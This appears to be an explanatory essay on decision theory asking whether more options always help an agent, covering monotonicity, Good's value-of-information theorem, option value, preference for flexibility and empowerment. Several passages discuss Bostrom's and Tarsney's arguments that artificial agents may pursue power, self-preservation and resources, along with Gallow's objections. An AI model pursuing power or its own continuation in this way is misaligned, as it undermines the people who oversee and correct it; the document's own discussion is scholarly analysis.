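# Does more freedom always raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals?

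## What does it mean to say that more freedom always helps an agent?

Decision theory studies how someone with given aims and beliefs should choose, and game theory extends this to cases in which several choosers affect one another. Writers in both fields, and in economics and political philosophy, often assume that giving people more freedom to choose cannot set them back, because they can ignore the options they do not want. Much ordinary advice rests on this assumption, such as keeping some savings in cash or waiting to sign a contract until you must. So does the political presumption that a law needs a justification while the absence of a law does not. In some well-studied cases, however, the assumption looks plainly wrong. How far these cases undermine the assumption depends on how it is interpreted, and people have interpreted it in several ways.

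An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a government. An agent's *option set*, which economists also call a menu, is everything it can do at a given point of choice. A *restriction* is anything that removes an option from that set, whether or not a person imposes it. A by-law that closes a bridge and a flood that carries the bridge away are both restrictions, because either one stops a traveller from crossing. Many political philosophers would separate the two, since they count only interference by other people as a loss of liberty.

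Suppose Mara wants to be at a friend's wedding by three o'clock, and she can take the train or drive. If she takes the train, she arrives on time with probability 0.8 and otherwise misses the whole day. If she drives, she arrives on time with probability 0.7, and otherwise bad traffic makes her miss the ceremony, but she still arrives for the dinner.

Which she should choose depends on what she is after. The usual tool here is *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are by the agent's goals. Each outcome gets a number, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, keeps all the numbers between 0 and 1, which loses nothing as long as the possible outcomes are finite in number. If Mara cares only about the ceremony, being on time is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. The train then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2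 × 0 = 0.8, which is just its chance of getting her there. The same holds for any goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve. If an action succeeds with probability $p$, its expected utility is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

So for a pass-or-fail goal, expected utility is the chance of achieving the goal. But most goals can be partly achieved. If Mara counts arriving for the dinner as worth 0.5, the car's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is higher than the train's, though nothing about the roads or the railway has changed.

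An option set needs a value too, or there is no way to ask whether a larger one is better. Tarsney gives a choice situation the value of the best expected utility available in it, on the assumption that the agent will go on to choose well. For a single choice from an option set $A$ this is

$$V(A) = \max_{a \in A} EU(a).$$

The set containing train and car is therefore worth 0.8 to Mara if only the ceremony counts, and 0.85 if the dinner counts for half. If a court suspends her driving licence, she loses nothing in the first case, because she was going to take the train anyway, and 0.05 in the second.

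"More freedom" must also mean a larger option set that still contains every original option. A higher number of options isn't enough, because the useful ones may be gone. If someone took away Mara's train and car and let her set off on foot in any of forty directions, she would have far more options but no chance of seeing the wedding.

### Four claims that share a slogan

Let $B$ be an option set that contains all of $A$ and something more. At least four claims pass under the name of "more freedom helps":

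1. More options never hurt: $V(B) \geq V(A)$.
2. More options always help: $V(B) > V(A)$.
3. More options help for most goals: $V(B) > V(A)$ on most of the goals an agent could have.
4. More options are worth paying for: $V(B) - V(A)$ is greater than the cost of getting from $A$ to $B$.

The claim that more options always help is the easiest to refute. Suppose Mara could also take a coach that reaches the wedding on time with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks down for the day. The coach is worse than the train on either version of her goal, so adding it doesn't improve her best chance of achieving that goal. An extra option raises the value of the set only if it is better than every option already there. Hardly anyone defends the claim when it is stated this plainly, but people assume it whenever they move from "it can't hurt" to "it will improve your chances".

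The claim that more freedom helps for most goals is about a whole population of goals, and every formal treatment has difficulty deciding how to count them. The count matters because an option can help with some goals and not others. Adding the car to the train does nothing for Mara if she wants only the ceremony, but it helps if she would settle for dinner. The claim about most goals can also be true when "more options never hurt" is false, and vice versa. An option that helps with nine goals out of ten and hurts with the tenth helps for most goals but still sometimes hurts. Adding the coach hurts nobody, but it helps only people who are unusually fond of coaches.

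None of the other claims settles whether extra options are worth what an agent must give up to get them. If Mara could make the car an option again by hiring a driver, she would gain 0.05 on the goal that includes dinner. But if the hire would use up money she values at 0.1 on the same scale, she should go by train. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow writes that being a billionaire might well help Gallow pursue various ends, but that the wealth is not worth the time it would take to get, especially given the likelihood of failing. Gallow also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources first would give that agent more options but delay the delivery.

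### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of this idea in political philosophy is a passing remark by John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it or what they wanted out of life. People who don't know their aims seem to have no basis for choosing, so Rawls let them assume that they would want more rather than less of what he called primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity, income and wealth. He granted that some might later find they did not want more, for religious reasons for example. But he argued that it was still rational to ask for more, because nobody would have to accept it, "nor does a person suffer from a greater liberty". A course handout, Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2006), reprints the passage under the question "Is more liberty always desirable?"

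The revised edition of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) keeps the point that nobody has to accept more but drops the clause about not suffering from a greater liberty, and the people choosing now only "normally" prefer more primary goods. The two parts of the original remark were never equivalent. Someone who is free to refuse an inheritance may still be worse off for having been offered it and having had to refuse it in front of the family. Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) is largely about harms of this kind. Rawls was also describing choosers who have coherent preferences, follow the plan that satisfies more of their desires and has the better chance of success, and feel no envy. The claim that more never hurts is much more likely to be true of them than of the rest of us.

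Ian Carter, a political philosopher at Pavia, stated the idea more carefully in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). According to *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with him, it was the first book-length treatment of the problems that arise if freedom can be measured by degree. One of those problems is what value the degrees have. Michael Garnett states a distinction that philosophers and economists have taken from Carter. A liberty has specific value as the liberty to do some particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street, and non-specific value simply as liberty. On Carter's definition, freedom has non-specific instrumental value if it is a means to something else of value, regardless of which particular freedoms a person has. He compared freedom to money, which people want for particular things, such as a recording of Mozart or a bar of chocolate, but also as a means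 to things they do not yet know they will want.

This is the claim about most goals, with one person's possible future goals in place of the goals of many different agents. The comparison with money is a good one, and it also shows the claim's limit, since the usefulness of money doesn't make every paid job worth taking.

Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer also defend a stronger claim, that freedom has value apart from the value of what one is free to do and of any other consequence. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, presents the case for this view and then argues against it. Vasilij, a contented Communist in 1970s Moscow, has only one option, being a Communist. Rose, an equally contented Communist in New York, has that option and nine worthless others. Many people judge that Rose has the better life, and since she does nothing with the nine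 extra options, the difference would have to lie in the freedom itself. Pellegrino replies that if the extent of freedom has value of its own, then enough worthless options must outweigh a small set that includes something good, which is hard to believe.

Most of this dispute does not bear on whether more freedom helps agents achieve their goals. Vasilij and Rose succeed equally at being Communists, so Rose's extra options have neither helped nor hurt her. Pellegrino's heap replaces the good option, whereas the claim that more options never hurt applies only if the agent keeps that option. The dispute does show that someone can value freedom for its own sake without having a view about whether it makes people more successful.

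The third source, Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is about artificial agents, but its definition applies to any agent. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of the agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Freedom is not one of them, but Tarsney's survey of proposals by Bostrom and others includes keeping one's options open.

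Bostrom says "wide range" rather than "always", and he gives exceptions. Better technology helps only if its benefits outweigh the time and resources needed to acquire it and learn to use it. An agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes up time or storage, or if it interferes with a strategic commitment. In a footnote, he observes that the value of information is never negative in formal models, but that these models rest on idealisations that often fail in practice, such as the assumption that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. Similarly, the claim about options is true in the model but may fail when the model's idealisations do not hold.

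He is less careful in the second half of the definition, where he infers from the usefulness of these things that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects that this conflates what would be good for an agent to have with what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. The billionaire example targets this inference. Something can help with most goals without being worth pursuing, so the inference needs a premise about what the agent would have to give up to get it, which the definition does not supply.

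### What counts as an unnecessary restriction

In practice, people usually propose removing only unnecessary restrictions. The claim that this helps an agent can be impossible to dispute or quite risky, depending on what they mean by "unnecessary."

Suppose we call a restriction unnecessary if removing it would not hinder the agent in achieving its goal. Then it is true by definition that removing an unnecessary restriction never hinders the agent. No evidence could show otherwise, because any restriction whose removal did harm would count as necessary. The claim also does not help anyone decide which restrictions to lift, because they would have to know the effect of lifting a restriction before they could call it unnecessary.

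Now suppose a restriction is unnecessary when the agent can see no purpose for it. We can check that beforehand, and the claim can now be false. Suppose Mara is driving to the wedding after all and comes to a barrier across a short cut, with no roadworks in sight and no sign to explain it. She goes the long way round and keeps her 0.7 chance of being on time. Without the barrier, she would have put her chance by the short cut at 0.95, taken it, and found the bridge down half a mile on. Removing the barrier would have raised her chances by her own estimate, but anyone who knew about the bridge would have said it cut them to almost nothing. Mara reasons well in both cases, but she doesn't know the bridge is down, and the barrier keeps her off that road anyway.

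The danger is that someone may defend the claim in the sense that makes it true by definition, then apply it in the other sense to every rule whose purpose they don't understand.

Gallow points out the same slide in the use of "cost-free". If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is always good to have, because cost-free abilities are never a drawback "just in virtue of the meaning of 'cost-free'". Gallow replies that cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are valuable in the same sense. Joseph Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, has written that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Under a definition like the one above, power would be useful simply by definition.

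Some writers define power instead as having more options available. Gallow thinks it much less clear that power in this sense is always worth having. A longer list of options takes longer to think through, so an agent can rationally prefer to choose from a short list drawn up by someone else. Having more options than the neighbours may also attract resentment and competition. A defender of the claim could reply that it covers only options without such drawbacks, but would then have to specify which options those are before seeing whether they harm anyone.

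To be worth arguing about, a version of the claim would have to state conditions on the agent and its situation that can be examined before the restriction is removed. These conditions are whether the option set contains a best option, whether the agent will find it and take it, whether the extra options use anything up, whether the agent will still have the same goals when it chooses, and whether everything outside the agent, including other people, will stay the same.

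## Under what conditions can an extra option never hurt?

Someone who gains an option and loses none can still do whatever they were going to do before. This is the idea behind *monotonicity*, the property that adding options never lowers the value of an option set. Stated exactly, if every option in $A$ is also in $B$, then

$$\max_{b \in B} EU(b) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in A} EU(a),$$

or $V(B) \geq V(A)$ for short.

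To prove it, let $a^*$ be a best option in the smaller set, $A$. The value of a set is the expected utility of its best option, so $EU(a^*) = V(A)$. Everything in $A$ is also in $B$, so $a^*$ is in $B$, and the best option in $B$ must have at least as high an expected utility as $a^*$. So $V(B) \geq EU(a^*) = V(A)$.

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants, or on the options being single acts. Tarsney lets an agent choose a whole strategy, which specifies what to do at every later choice, so the same proof covers sequences of choices. His propositions about power and most goals start from this set-up.

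### When an extra option adds something

Suppose Ines, a climber, wants to reach a certain summit on Saturday and cares about nothing else that day. She knows two ways up. The west face gives her a 50% chance and the ridge gives her 70%, so her option set is worth 0.7. If a friend shows her a gully with a 60% chance, the set is still worth 0.7, because she will still take the ridge. If the friend shows her a route with an 80% chance instead, she takes it and gains ten percentage points. In general, adding a single option $x$ raises the value of the set by

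$$V(A \cup \{x\}) - V(A) = \max\{0,\; EU(x) - V(A)\}.$$

Dean (2022) argues for monotonicity by the same two cases in *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture notes on behavioural economics. Usually the new option adds nothing, as the coach added nothing for Mara. If Ines heard about routes in random order of quality, the second would have a one in two chance of being the best so far, but the tenth would have only a one in ten chance.

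The gully may still be worth having. If a rockfall closes the ridge, Ines is left with the west face at 50%, and the gully then adds ten points. Its 60% may also be an average. Suppose the gully gives her a 90% chance if the snow has frozen overnight and 30% after a mild night, with the two equally likely, while the ridge gives her 70% either way. If she will know which kind of night it was before she sets out, she can take the gully on frozen mornings and the ridge on mild ones. Dean gives the value of a set to an agent who will know the state of the world $s$ before choosing as

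$$V(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, \max_{x \in A} u(x, s).$$

Under this formula, an option adds nothing if it would not be the single best one in any state that might arise. An option that is second best on average can still be the best in some states.

### Where the proof depends on each condition

Adding numbers to a list never lowers its maximum, provided the maxima exist. But whether an agent with more options will do at least as well depends on five conditions.

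The proof begins by picking a best option, so one must exist (the *existence* condition). Any finite set has a best option, or several tied for best, but an infinite set may have none. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, assumes for simplicity that the agent has only finitely many acts to choose from. Suppose Ines does better the later she sets off, as long as she leaves before six. If she can leave only at five, she leaves at five. If she can leave at any moment before six, there is always a later moment available, and if she rejects every departure time that a later one would beat, she never leaves.

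The next step carries $a^*$ over into the larger set and assumes it is worth as much there. Write $EU(a; A)$ for the expected utility of $a$ when the option set is $A$. Then the proof goes through only if

$$EU(a^*; B) \;\geq\; EU(a^*; A).$$

An extra option can hurt if it uses up something the agent needs. The *no cost* condition rules this out by requiring that having, keeping and considering an option use up nothing. If Ines has to carry an ice axe and crampons to keep the gully as an option, the weight might cut her chance of succeeding on the ridge from 70% to 65%. She would then be worse off even though she goes up the ridge anyway.

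An extra option can also hurt if its availability changes something outside the agent, such as what other people do. *Independence* is the condition that no such change happens. Suppose Ines's brother comes along to hold the rope only because she has nobody else. A less capable stranger offers to climb with her, and she declines. Her brother hears of the offer and stays at home, so her best remaining chance is 50%.

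The final step assumes that the agent actually gets $V(B)$ from $B$. This requires *accurate choice*, meaning the agent finds and takes the best option given its information. Suppose Ines has the correct walking times for a new route but adds them up wrongly. She thinks the route has a 90% chance of success when it has a 40% chance, and she gives up the ridge for it.

For an extra option never to hurt, the agent must also have *stable goals*, meaning that its goals when it chooses are the ones by which we judge the result. Suppose a hut opens halfway up the ridge. At breakfast Ines would rather reach the summit than sit by a stove, but at noon, cold and wet, she prefers the stove, so she stops at the hut and doesn't reach the summit.

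The same example can violate different conditions depending on the details. Dean describes a dieter who would rather eat at a restaurant that serves fish and salad than at one that also serves burgers. If the dieter expects to give in, the dieter's goals are unstable. If the dieter expects to resist, but only with effort, the burger is a burden even if the dieter never orders it.

Accurate choice does not require true beliefs, so Mara would have met that condition even if she took the short cut with the fallen bridge. Monotonicity is about expected utility, so a larger set of options can lead to a worse outcome even when all five conditions hold.

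### Free information as an extra option

A thermometer at the foot of the mountain adds to what Ines can do, even though it adds no new route to the summit, because she can now choose her route based on the reading.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will use it rationally. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given some of our evidence and another given all of it. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why should we bet according to the second? Good answered that we can expect to do at least as well by using all the evidence, provided it is free to consult.

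Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version of the idea on two manuscript pages in the 1920s. The pages were published sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). Torsell adds that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about a series of bets in 1931.

Suppose the thermometer reliably shows whether the snow froze. If Ines ignores it, she takes the ridge and has a 70% chance of success. If she reads it first, she takes the gully after a frozen night and the ridge after a mild one, which raises her chance by ten percentage points, to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%.

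We can see why this is monotonicity again by treating each rule for using the reading as an option, which we'll call a plan.

| Plan | Chance if frozen | Chance if mild | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge whatever the reading | 0.9 × 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gully whatever the reading | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gully if frozen, ridge if mild | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Ridge if frozen, gully if mild | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

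Ines has only the two plans that take the same route whatever the reading until she gets the thermometer, which gives her all four. The larger set contains the smaller one, so its best plan can't be worse. One of the new plans, at 0.5, is worse than anything she had before, but she doesn't have to choose it.

The general proof has the same structure. Let the possible results of an observation be $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and let $EU(a \mid e_k)$ be the expected utility of act $a$ once the agent has learned $e_k$. Then

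$$\max_{a} \sum_k P(e_k)\, EU(a \mid e_k) \;\leq\; \sum_k P(e_k)\, \max_{a} EU(a \mid e_k).$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, when one act has to serve for every result. The right side is the value of looking first and then taking the best act for the result that comes up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls them the maximum of an average and the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare them to the options of a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't yield less income in any state, so it can't yield less in total.

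The information need not be reliable. In Ahmed and Salow's example, you can bet a dollar at even odds on a horse called Red Rum, and you can hear a free tip first. Suppose you think the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse wins 70% of the time when he forecasts a win and 20% when he forecasts a loss. Without the tip you would not bet, because betting has an expected loss of ten cents. With the tip you bet only if he forecasts a win, and your expected gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20 cents. A tipster who was wrong as often as this one is right would be worth just as much, since you could bet when he forecast a loss.

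Skyrms notes that the gain is strictly positive if the result has any chance of affecting the decision. If the gully gave Ines a 65% chance of success on frozen mornings and 55% on mild ones, she would take the ridge either way, and the thermometer would not improve her chances.

She also has to be free to ignore the reading. Suppose the thermometer is broken and shows frost or no frost at random, and the club requires her to take the gully on one reading and the ridge on the other. Her chance is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, which is worse than having no thermometer. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a similar result for a cautious agent who has a range of probabilities and judges each plan by its lowest expected value within that range. Free information cannot lower the value of the agent's best plan as long as plans that ignore the information remain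 available, but it can if the agent has to act on it.

### What Good had to assume

Good's assumptions closely match the five conditions. He considered a finite list of acts, so a best one exists. He also assumed that the observation is free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this means it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money.

Skyrms adds that looking must not change the acts or the facts they depend on. His example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello replies that he lit it earlier to make sure. The test used up the match, so striking it afterward was no longer the same act.

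On Skyrms's account, the agent must be certain that it will choose accurately, meaning that it will revise its probabilities correctly in light of the result and then take the best act. He imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst act available. Either might do well to refuse free information. Good also used the same utilities before and after the observation, which amounts to assuming that the agent's goals are stable.

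*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) defines independence as the requirement that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states. The paper also credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that acquiring information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond. Schwarz describes a case in which a predictor fills two boxes based on whether she expects the agent to look out of the window first.

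Whether some cases count as exceptions depends on how we describe them. Schwarz imagines someone who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but who can first find out for free who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader sensibly refuses. If we count the lost suspense as a cost, the information isn't free, and the case is no exception to the claim about free information. That seems fair here, but the same move made the claim about cost-free power true by definition. Savage raises the same worry about expected utility in general, using the example of a pilot who risks his life on a stunt. If the pilot needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt is a kind of advertising and fits the theory. But Savage warns that such reinterpretations can be strained enough to make the theory a tautology.

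Good's theorem also depends on an assumption that is not among the five conditions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered from 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell its position only to within one place. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, or 60 cents for the same bet on even. Without looking, you value each bet at 50 cents and buy neither. Suppose you look and the hand is at 53. Your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the bet on even looks worth about 67 cents. You buy it and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so looking costs you 60 cents for certain.

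After the agent looks, "never bet" is still one of its plans and is still better than what it ends up doing, so monotonicity holds for the plans. But Good also assumes that an agent carries out the best plan by taking the best act after each result. This holds if the possible results exclude one another and the agent knows which one it got, but it fails on the clock, where the possible results overlap.

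An obvious objection is that you could tell you were seeing the range from 52 to 54 and work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that it's far from obvious that people can always tell exactly what their evidence is, and that advice supposed to be a platitude shouldn't depend on it. The example also depends on its details, since looking would be worthwhile if a glance left you 80% confident of the true position. They instead advise you to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", which is close to choosing a plan.

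### Freeing one agent and freeing everyone

Monotonicity compares two option sets for one agent while everything else stays the same. Suppose a locked gate blocks the road to the foot of Ines's ridge. If the farmer lends her a key, she can drive in, start fresh and reach the summit with probability 0.8, or she can still walk in and reach it with probability 0.7, as before. The key can't hurt her as long as nobody reacts to her having it. Proposals to remove restrictions often involve a different comparison, because other things change too.

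If the council removes the gate, everyone gets the same new option as Ines. A hundred people drive up, a queue forms at the one steep step on the ridge, and her chance of success falls to 0.55 whether she drove or walked. It could also have risen, if the crowd had trodden a path through deep snow. Her expected utility from an act depends on everyone else's option set, $A_{-i}$, as well as her own, $A_i$. The proof applies when only $A_i$ grows, as it does with the key, so it doesn't cover removing the gate, which enlarges both sets.

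So even if every climber tells the council that a key would help, the council could be wrong to conclude that they would all gain if it removed the gate. Each climber may have correctly judged the effect of adding one car to the road, but removing the gate would let all of them drive.

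## What is it worth to keep options open?

Reading the thermometer at the foot of the mountain raised Ines's chance of success only because both routes were still open. If her club had made her book a route the evening before, she would have booked the ridge, and the reading would have come too late to change her route. *Option value* is the gain from being able to choose later, with more information, instead of now.

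Suppose an agent can take route A, which gets through only if the world is in state 1, or route B, which gets through only in state 2. State 1 has a probability of 60% and state 2 has a probability of 40%. An agent that commits now should take A, which gives it a 60% chance. An agent that waits until it knows the state can take whichever route works, so it is certain to succeed. The option value is the difference, 40 percentage points. If $u(a,s)$ is the utility of act $a$ in state $s$, the general formula is

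$$\text{option value} = E\big[\max_a u(a,s)\big] - \max_a E\big[u(a,s)\big],$$

or the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation. These are the two sides of Good's inequality, so option value is never negative. It is zero if one act is best in every state.

The formula assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting, which is often false. Suppose there is a 50% risk that both routes lapse while the agent waits. Waiting then gives it a 50% chance of success, compared with 60% if it commits to A at once, so it should commit. It should wait only if the risk is below 40%.

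The value of waiting also depends on which route might lapse. If only B might lapse, again with a 50% chance, the agent still has A for state 1, and waiting gives it a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% chance of success. The accuracy of the information matters too. If the agent will get a report on the state that is right 80% of the time, waiting gives it at most an 80% chance, and a 25% risk of losing both routes lowers that to 60%, the same as taking A now. If the report is right only 60% of the time, the agent can do no better than take A whatever the report says, so it has no reason to accept any risk by waiting.

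None of this conflicts with monotonicity. Having the option to wait can't hurt this agent, because it can still commit to A immediately, but waiting can hurt it. The advice to keep your options open is advice to wait, so monotonicity alone doesn't justify it.

*Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 1995) shows that one natural measure of an act's flexibility ranks acts in the same order as expected utility. The measure is brittleness, the average amount by which an act's utility falls short of that of the best act for whichever state occurs. Route A has a brittleness of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and route B has 0.6. The average utility of the best act is the same whichever act we are scoring, so the least brittle act is always the one with the highest expected utility.

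Their other score averages over every probability the agent might come to assign to state 1, weighting each equally. By this score, the most flexible act can differ from the best one. Suppose a route C gets through 55% of the time in either state. The agent does better with A, which it expects to get through 60% of the time. But averaged over all the probabilities, A gets through only 50% of the time, so C is less brittle. An agent that chose C for this reason would be acting as if the two states were equally likely, which makes sense only if it has little confidence in its 60% estimate.

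### Preferring the larger set

An observer usually can't see what an agent expects to learn, but may be able to see which sets of options it prefers. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps worked out what such preferences can reveal. He considered someone who picks a set of options now and one item from it later, like a diner who books a restaurant and then orders from its menu.

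Kreps assumed that the agent can rank all the option sets consistently, and that it finds each set at least as good as any of its subsets. This is what he meant by a preference for flexibility. His remaining axiom is that if adding the options in $B$ to $A$ makes no difference, then adding them to any larger set that contains $A$ makes no difference either:

$$A \sim A \cup B \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; A \cup C \sim A \cup B \cup C,$$

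where $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent. If fish adds nothing to a menu of steak because the diner would never be in the mood to prefer it, it adds nothing to a menu of steak and pasta.

For a finite number of items, Kreps proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when we can describe it as having a list of possible future tastes $s$ and valuing each set by

$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} u(x,s).$$

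Kreps's diner, who is unsure which dish they will want, can strictly prefer a menu with both steak and fish to a menu with only one of them. A diner who knew what they would want would gain nothing from the second dish. If the diner expects to want steak with probability 0.6 and fish with probability 0.4, and cares only about getting the right dish, the steak menu is worth 0.6, the fish menu 0.4, and the menu with both 1, just like the two routes.

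So the same arithmetic applies when the agent is uncertain about its own tastes, and we can infer that uncertainty from its choices. But the choices don't reveal how likely the agent thinks each mood is, because a mood that is twice as likely but matters half as much contributes the same amount to the sum. They don't even reveal which moods the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, identified those moods by letting the agent choose among a richer collection of sets. They also allowed it to prefer commitment in some contingencies, as someone who expects temptation might. They note that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, which would cover a hiker who packs a penknife without being able to say what for.

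An agent can prefer larger sets of options for reasons other than foresight. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) examines an agent with the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under the usual assumptions in this literature, if such an agent is even slightly indecisive, it prefers any set of options to that set's subsets. For example, it would never choose a restaurant for having no dessert menu, even if it knew it would regret eating dessert.

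### Irreversible choices

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* applied option value to irreversible choices. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, and the dam would be worth 10 in each decade. The wild valley is worth 8 in the first decade. In the second, it will be worth either 2 or 16, with equal probability, and the government will learn which before that decade begins.

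| Plan | First decade | Second decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never build | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Build in ten years, whatever happens | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 8 | 13 | 21 |

A planner who used the valley's average value of 9 in place of its uncertain value would build now. But a government that waits can build if the valley turns out to be worth 2 and keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 16, which gives an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13. Waiting is therefore the best plan. The extra 3 in the second decade is the expected value of the better option (13) minus the higher of the two options' expected values (10). Economists call this difference quasi-option value when it comes from avoiding an irreversible step.

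Arrow and Fisher showed that this value exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk and cares only about the average. Henry showed that in all-or-nothing choices like this one, working with averages sometimes leads the planner to take the irreversible step too soon, but never to hold off when building at once would have been better.

The example depends on both irreversibility and the prospect of learning. If the government would learn nothing, the best it could do by waiting is 18, so it should build now. If it could remove the dam later at no cost, it should also build now, because it would get 10 in the first decade and 13 in the second. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the valley's last herd will die of thirst without a reservoir, putting off the dam for ten years removes the option of saving the herd.

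Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) turned the idea into a rule for firms. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the income from building now is worth $2,200, for a profit of $600. Standard investment advice would be to go ahead. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit in today's money is

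$$0.5 \times \left(3{,}000 - \frac{1{,}600}{1.1}\right) \approx \$773.$$

The firm gives up this year's widget, but it never gets stuck with a factory that isn't worth what it cost.

For a project whose value moves up and down continuously, the rule is to invest only when that value reaches

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I,$$

where $I$ is the cost and $\beta$ is the larger root of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + (r-\delta)\beta - r = 0$. Here $r$ is the interest rate, $\sigma$ is the volatility of the project's value, and $\delta$ is the rate of income the firm forgoes by waiting. If $r$ and $\delta$ are both 4% and $\sigma$ is 20%, then $\beta = 2$, and the firm should hold off until the project is worth twice what it costs. At a volatility of 30% the multiple rises to about 2.8. If volatility stays at 20% but waiting forgoes 8% a year, it falls to about 1.4.

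This adds a threshold to the 1974 work. A firm that invests gives up its option to invest later, so the project must be worth at least the cost of the factory plus the value of that option. The basic model assumes that no rival can take the project while the firm waits. If one can, the option might lapse, like the routes discussed earlier.

### Keeping options open as a rule

All these calculations require some idea of what the agent wants, or might come to want. In 2005 three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed a measure that doesn't, which they called *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n$ and the reading $S_{t+n}$ that follows it,

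$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

$I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits the reading gives about which actions the agent took. The maximum is taken over every way of picking the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

In a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach and tell apart. With eight such states, its empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If it has a hundred actions but can't perceive any difference between their results, its empowerment is zero.

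Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment on simulated grids. An agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 61 cells in five moves, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Next to a box it can't move, this falls to as little as 5.86 bits because the box is in the way. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. In a maze of a hundred cells, cells with high empowerment tended to have short average distances to all the others, which makes them good places for an agent to stand when it doesn't yet know where it will have to go. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, call this preparedness and compare it to owning a corkscrew when you have no bottle to open.

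But the measure gives all distinguishable futures the same weight, regardless of their value. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine animals that live in total darkness but can produce a flash visible to their own eyes. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no other use.

A more serious problem arises if the goal lies in a dead end. Suppose an agent stands at a junction from which it can reach eight places. One is a pit that it can't climb out of, and its goal is at the bottom. At the junction it has 3 bits of empowerment. In the pit every action leaves it where it is, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that wants to achieve its goal should jump in, but one that maximises empowerment never will. An option-value calculation would favour jumping in, because it would give the goal its full value and the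 other seven places none.

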